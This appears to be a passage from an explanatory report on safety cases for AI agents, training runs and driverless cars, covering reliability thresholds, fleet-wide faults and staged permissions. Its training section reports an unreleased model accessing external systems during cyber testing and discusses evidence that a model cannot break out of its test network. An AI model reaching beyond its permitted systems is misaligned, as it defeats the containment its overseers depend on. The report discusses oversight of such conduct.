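GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% with only 10.9% of its cases reviewed, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the standard only by sending every case to a person, which the researchers don't count as deploying it.

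The biggest weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases, so the 90% accuracy for reviewers is an assumption. It may be too high, because the cases an agent is unsure about are often harder for people too. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate how accurate reviewers would have to be. Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna would need them to be right 89.0% of the time. A hospital should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on either result.

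The target is also low. A system that is right 76% of the time gets almost one case in four wrong, which may be acceptable for a first look through old records but not for choosing treatments. When the researchers raised the target to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI companies, so an independent repeat of the study would be useful. Even so, requiring a fixed rule to pass a test on new cases is clearly better than approving an agent because of its average score.

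### Permission to continue training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models, can continue. Models can take harmful actions before release, while their developers are still training and testing them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

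A safety case for training needs a different main claim from one for release. The claim might be that the model can't reach any computer outside the test network during the next two weeks of training. The evidence could include specialists' attempts to break out of the network, records of network traffic and a list of the model's permissions, but how well the model answers users' questions would be almost irrelevant.

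This evidence can also go out of date quickly, because training is meant to make the model more capable, and a barrier that held in one test may fail against the model two weeks later. A developer would therefore need to repeat the tests at agreed points and stop training if the results no longer supported the claim. The proposal would be much weaker if the company that wants to continue training could also approve its own safety case.

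### How safe is safe enough?

A safety case still needs a threshold, defined by two numbers: how safe the system should be and how sure we should be of that before releasing it.

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year on the trips that a fleet of driverless cars could take over. The evidence suggests that the cars would kill 80, so waiting a year would cost 20 lives. But there is a probability q that the evidence is wrong and the cars would kill 150, in which case releasing them would cost 50 lives. Releasing them now leads to fewer expected deaths if

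20 × (1 − q) > 50 × q

which is true when q is below 20/70, or about 29%. If good monitoring would reveal the problem and stop the fleet after six months, the possible loss falls to 25 lives and the limit rises to 20/45, or about 44%. Better monitoring can therefore justify an earlier release.

Releasing only a tenth of the cars would reduce the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change the 29%. But it would let the operator learn from a small fleet before risking a large one.

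This is the basic argument for releasing cars once they beat the average human driver, which Kalra and Groves made with much more detailed models. Deaths that occur while regulators wait for a better car matter as much as deaths caused by driverless cars, even though nobody can identify the people an earlier release would have saved. The UK government similarly argues against setting a standard above "careful and competent", because it expects a higher standard to delay the cars and their safety benefits. It cites Waymo's American results as support but accepts that other companies' cars may perform differently. The argument for early release only works for cars that are safer than human drivers.

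One objection is that a system can reduce risk on average while increasing it for some people. Suppose the 100 deaths under human driving are 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians, and driverless cars would change this to 40 and 40. The total falls to 80, but a third more pedestrians die, and they may never have chosen to ride in the cars. A regulator could require that the risk not rise for any major group of road users, as Waymo already does for broad classes of road user in its simulated tests. This could delay some cars that would save lives overall, but it seems a reasonable condition for a company that profits from the risk.

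Rare disasters can also reverse the result of the calculation. If a cyberattack that killed 300 people happened once every ten years on average, it would add 30 deaths a year and raise the expected total from 80 to 110. Crash statistics can easily miss such a risk, so the safety case needs separate evidence about security.

### When every car makes the same mistake

Cars with the same software can all make the same bad decision. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Any of the company's other cars might have done the same, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

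Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of crashing on the first day of a new road layout. If the cars' errors are independent, about ten will crash, and there will rarely be more than 20. If they all share one fault that has a 1% chance of appearing that day, there is a 99% chance of no crashes and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but a city's hospitals could cope with 20 crashes in a day and not with 1,000.

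Shared faults make the evidence weaker than it looks. A day without crashes in a fleet of 1,000 cars counts as 1,000 observations if the cars' errors are independent, but as only one if a single condition would affect every car. A larger fleet therefore can't show how the software would handle a condition that none of the cars has met.

One great advantage of shared software over human drivers is that a single repair can fix every car. The operator can also install an update in a few cars first and limit how many cars operate in one place. Both precautions are small burdens compared with discovering a fault in the whole fleet at once.

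### What still counts after a change

A safety case covers a particular version of a system in a particular place. When either changes, the evaluator should check which claims relied on evidence that the change affects. If the hospital robot gets new wheels, engineers need to repeat the braking and crash tests, but the proof about its route-planning program still holds. If they retrain the network that recognises doors and people, they need to repeat most of the tests.

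If the robot moves to another hospital, the crash tests probably still apply, but the delivery record may not, because the doors, lifts and crowds are different. The staff drills don't apply, because different nurses will have to respond.

Chatrath and colleagues give similar rules for AI agents. If a company changes only its target, it can recalculate the result from existing records. If it changes what counts as correct, it can regrade the saved runs if the logs contain enough information. If it changes the agent, its tools or the kind of cases, it has to rerun the agent.

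Repeating the whole approval for every update would improve safety in one way, but it would also delay repairs, which is dangerous. A Dutch proposal from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would have regulators oversee how manufacturers develop, test and change their AI, without approving each new model again. This could work for small changes, but it relies on the manufacturer to recognise which changes are small. The update behind Waymo's school-bus violations showed that this isn't always easy.

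The problem is harder if one neural network does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the car's path. In October, Japan raised concerns that such a network's decisions are hard to inspect. Engineers can't easily show that a change affects only one part of the driving, so they should expect to repeat more of the tests.

### Widening permission and taking it back

Operators don't have to choose between full permission and none. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars for public use. The hospital could also widen its robot's permission in stages:

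| Stage | What the robot may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the service corridor with a person walking beside it | 300 trips without a contact that the person had to prevent or that happened anyway |
| 2 | Use the corridor alone, with someone watching remotely | 3,000 trips without a harmful contact, and successful staff drills |
| 3 | Use the public lobby with a person beside it | 3,000 trips without a contact, including visiting hours |
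| 4 | Use both routes alone | Continued monitoring |

The person comes back at stage 3 because thousands of trips through a corridor are weak evidence about trips through a lobby full of visitors. The hospital should also set the number of trips in advance. If managers check the record every day and widen the permission as soon as the results look good, they may be widening it because of a week of good luck.

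Evaluators also need to count human interventions carefully, because a safe trip that included one isn't evidence that the car could have finished alone. During a demonstration of Wayve's car for journalists, for example, the operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben.

Each stage should have warning signs that lead people to reduce or withdraw the system's permission to act. Suppose the robot normally loses 3% of samples, and the hospital stops it for checks if it loses eight or more in 100 trips. This rule would cause a false alarm in about 1% of 100-trip batches. If the robot's door check stopped working and the loss rate rose to 10%, the first 100 trips would have about a 79% chance of triggering the alarm.

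Waiting for a pattern of serious injuries is too dangerous, so evaluators also look for earlier warnings. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested such warnings on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision had an AUROC of 0.832. Both measures are useful for some crashes, but neither would show that a car was about to pass a stopped school bus.

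Some problems should stop a system even if nobody has been hurt. These include leaving its permitted area without detecting it, running software that nobody has assessed, and losing the records needed to investigate the system. Misleading a regulator is another, because it casts doubt on the rest of the company's evidence. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

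Briefly stopping a whole fleet after one serious crash can be the best choice until investigators know more, because the crash may be evidence of a fault that every car shares. Keeping the cars off the road would be outcome bias if investigators had already found that the decision was sound and the risk was no higher than the safety case had claimed.

### Who should judge the case

The developer usually has to write the safety case, because nobody else knows the system as well. But a developer who wants to release a product has reasons to choose favourable tests and explain away awkward results. This can happen without dishonesty, since people who have spent years building a robot may find it hard to imagine how it will fail.

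A safety case can become paperwork for a decision that people have already made. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. The outside company acting as independent adviser supported their work without checking it properly.

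An assessor from another company is independent only if its pay doesn't depend on approval and it has access to the raw logs, time to run new tests and the power to refuse approval. For the hospital robot, the assessor could choose the hours of the delivery trial, hold a staff drill without warning and place an obstacle that the developer hasn't seen. Outside assessors will know less about the robot than its designers do and may raise some doubts that are easy to answer. The designers can answer those in writing, and the hospital should see any remaining disagreement before it lets the robot work alone.
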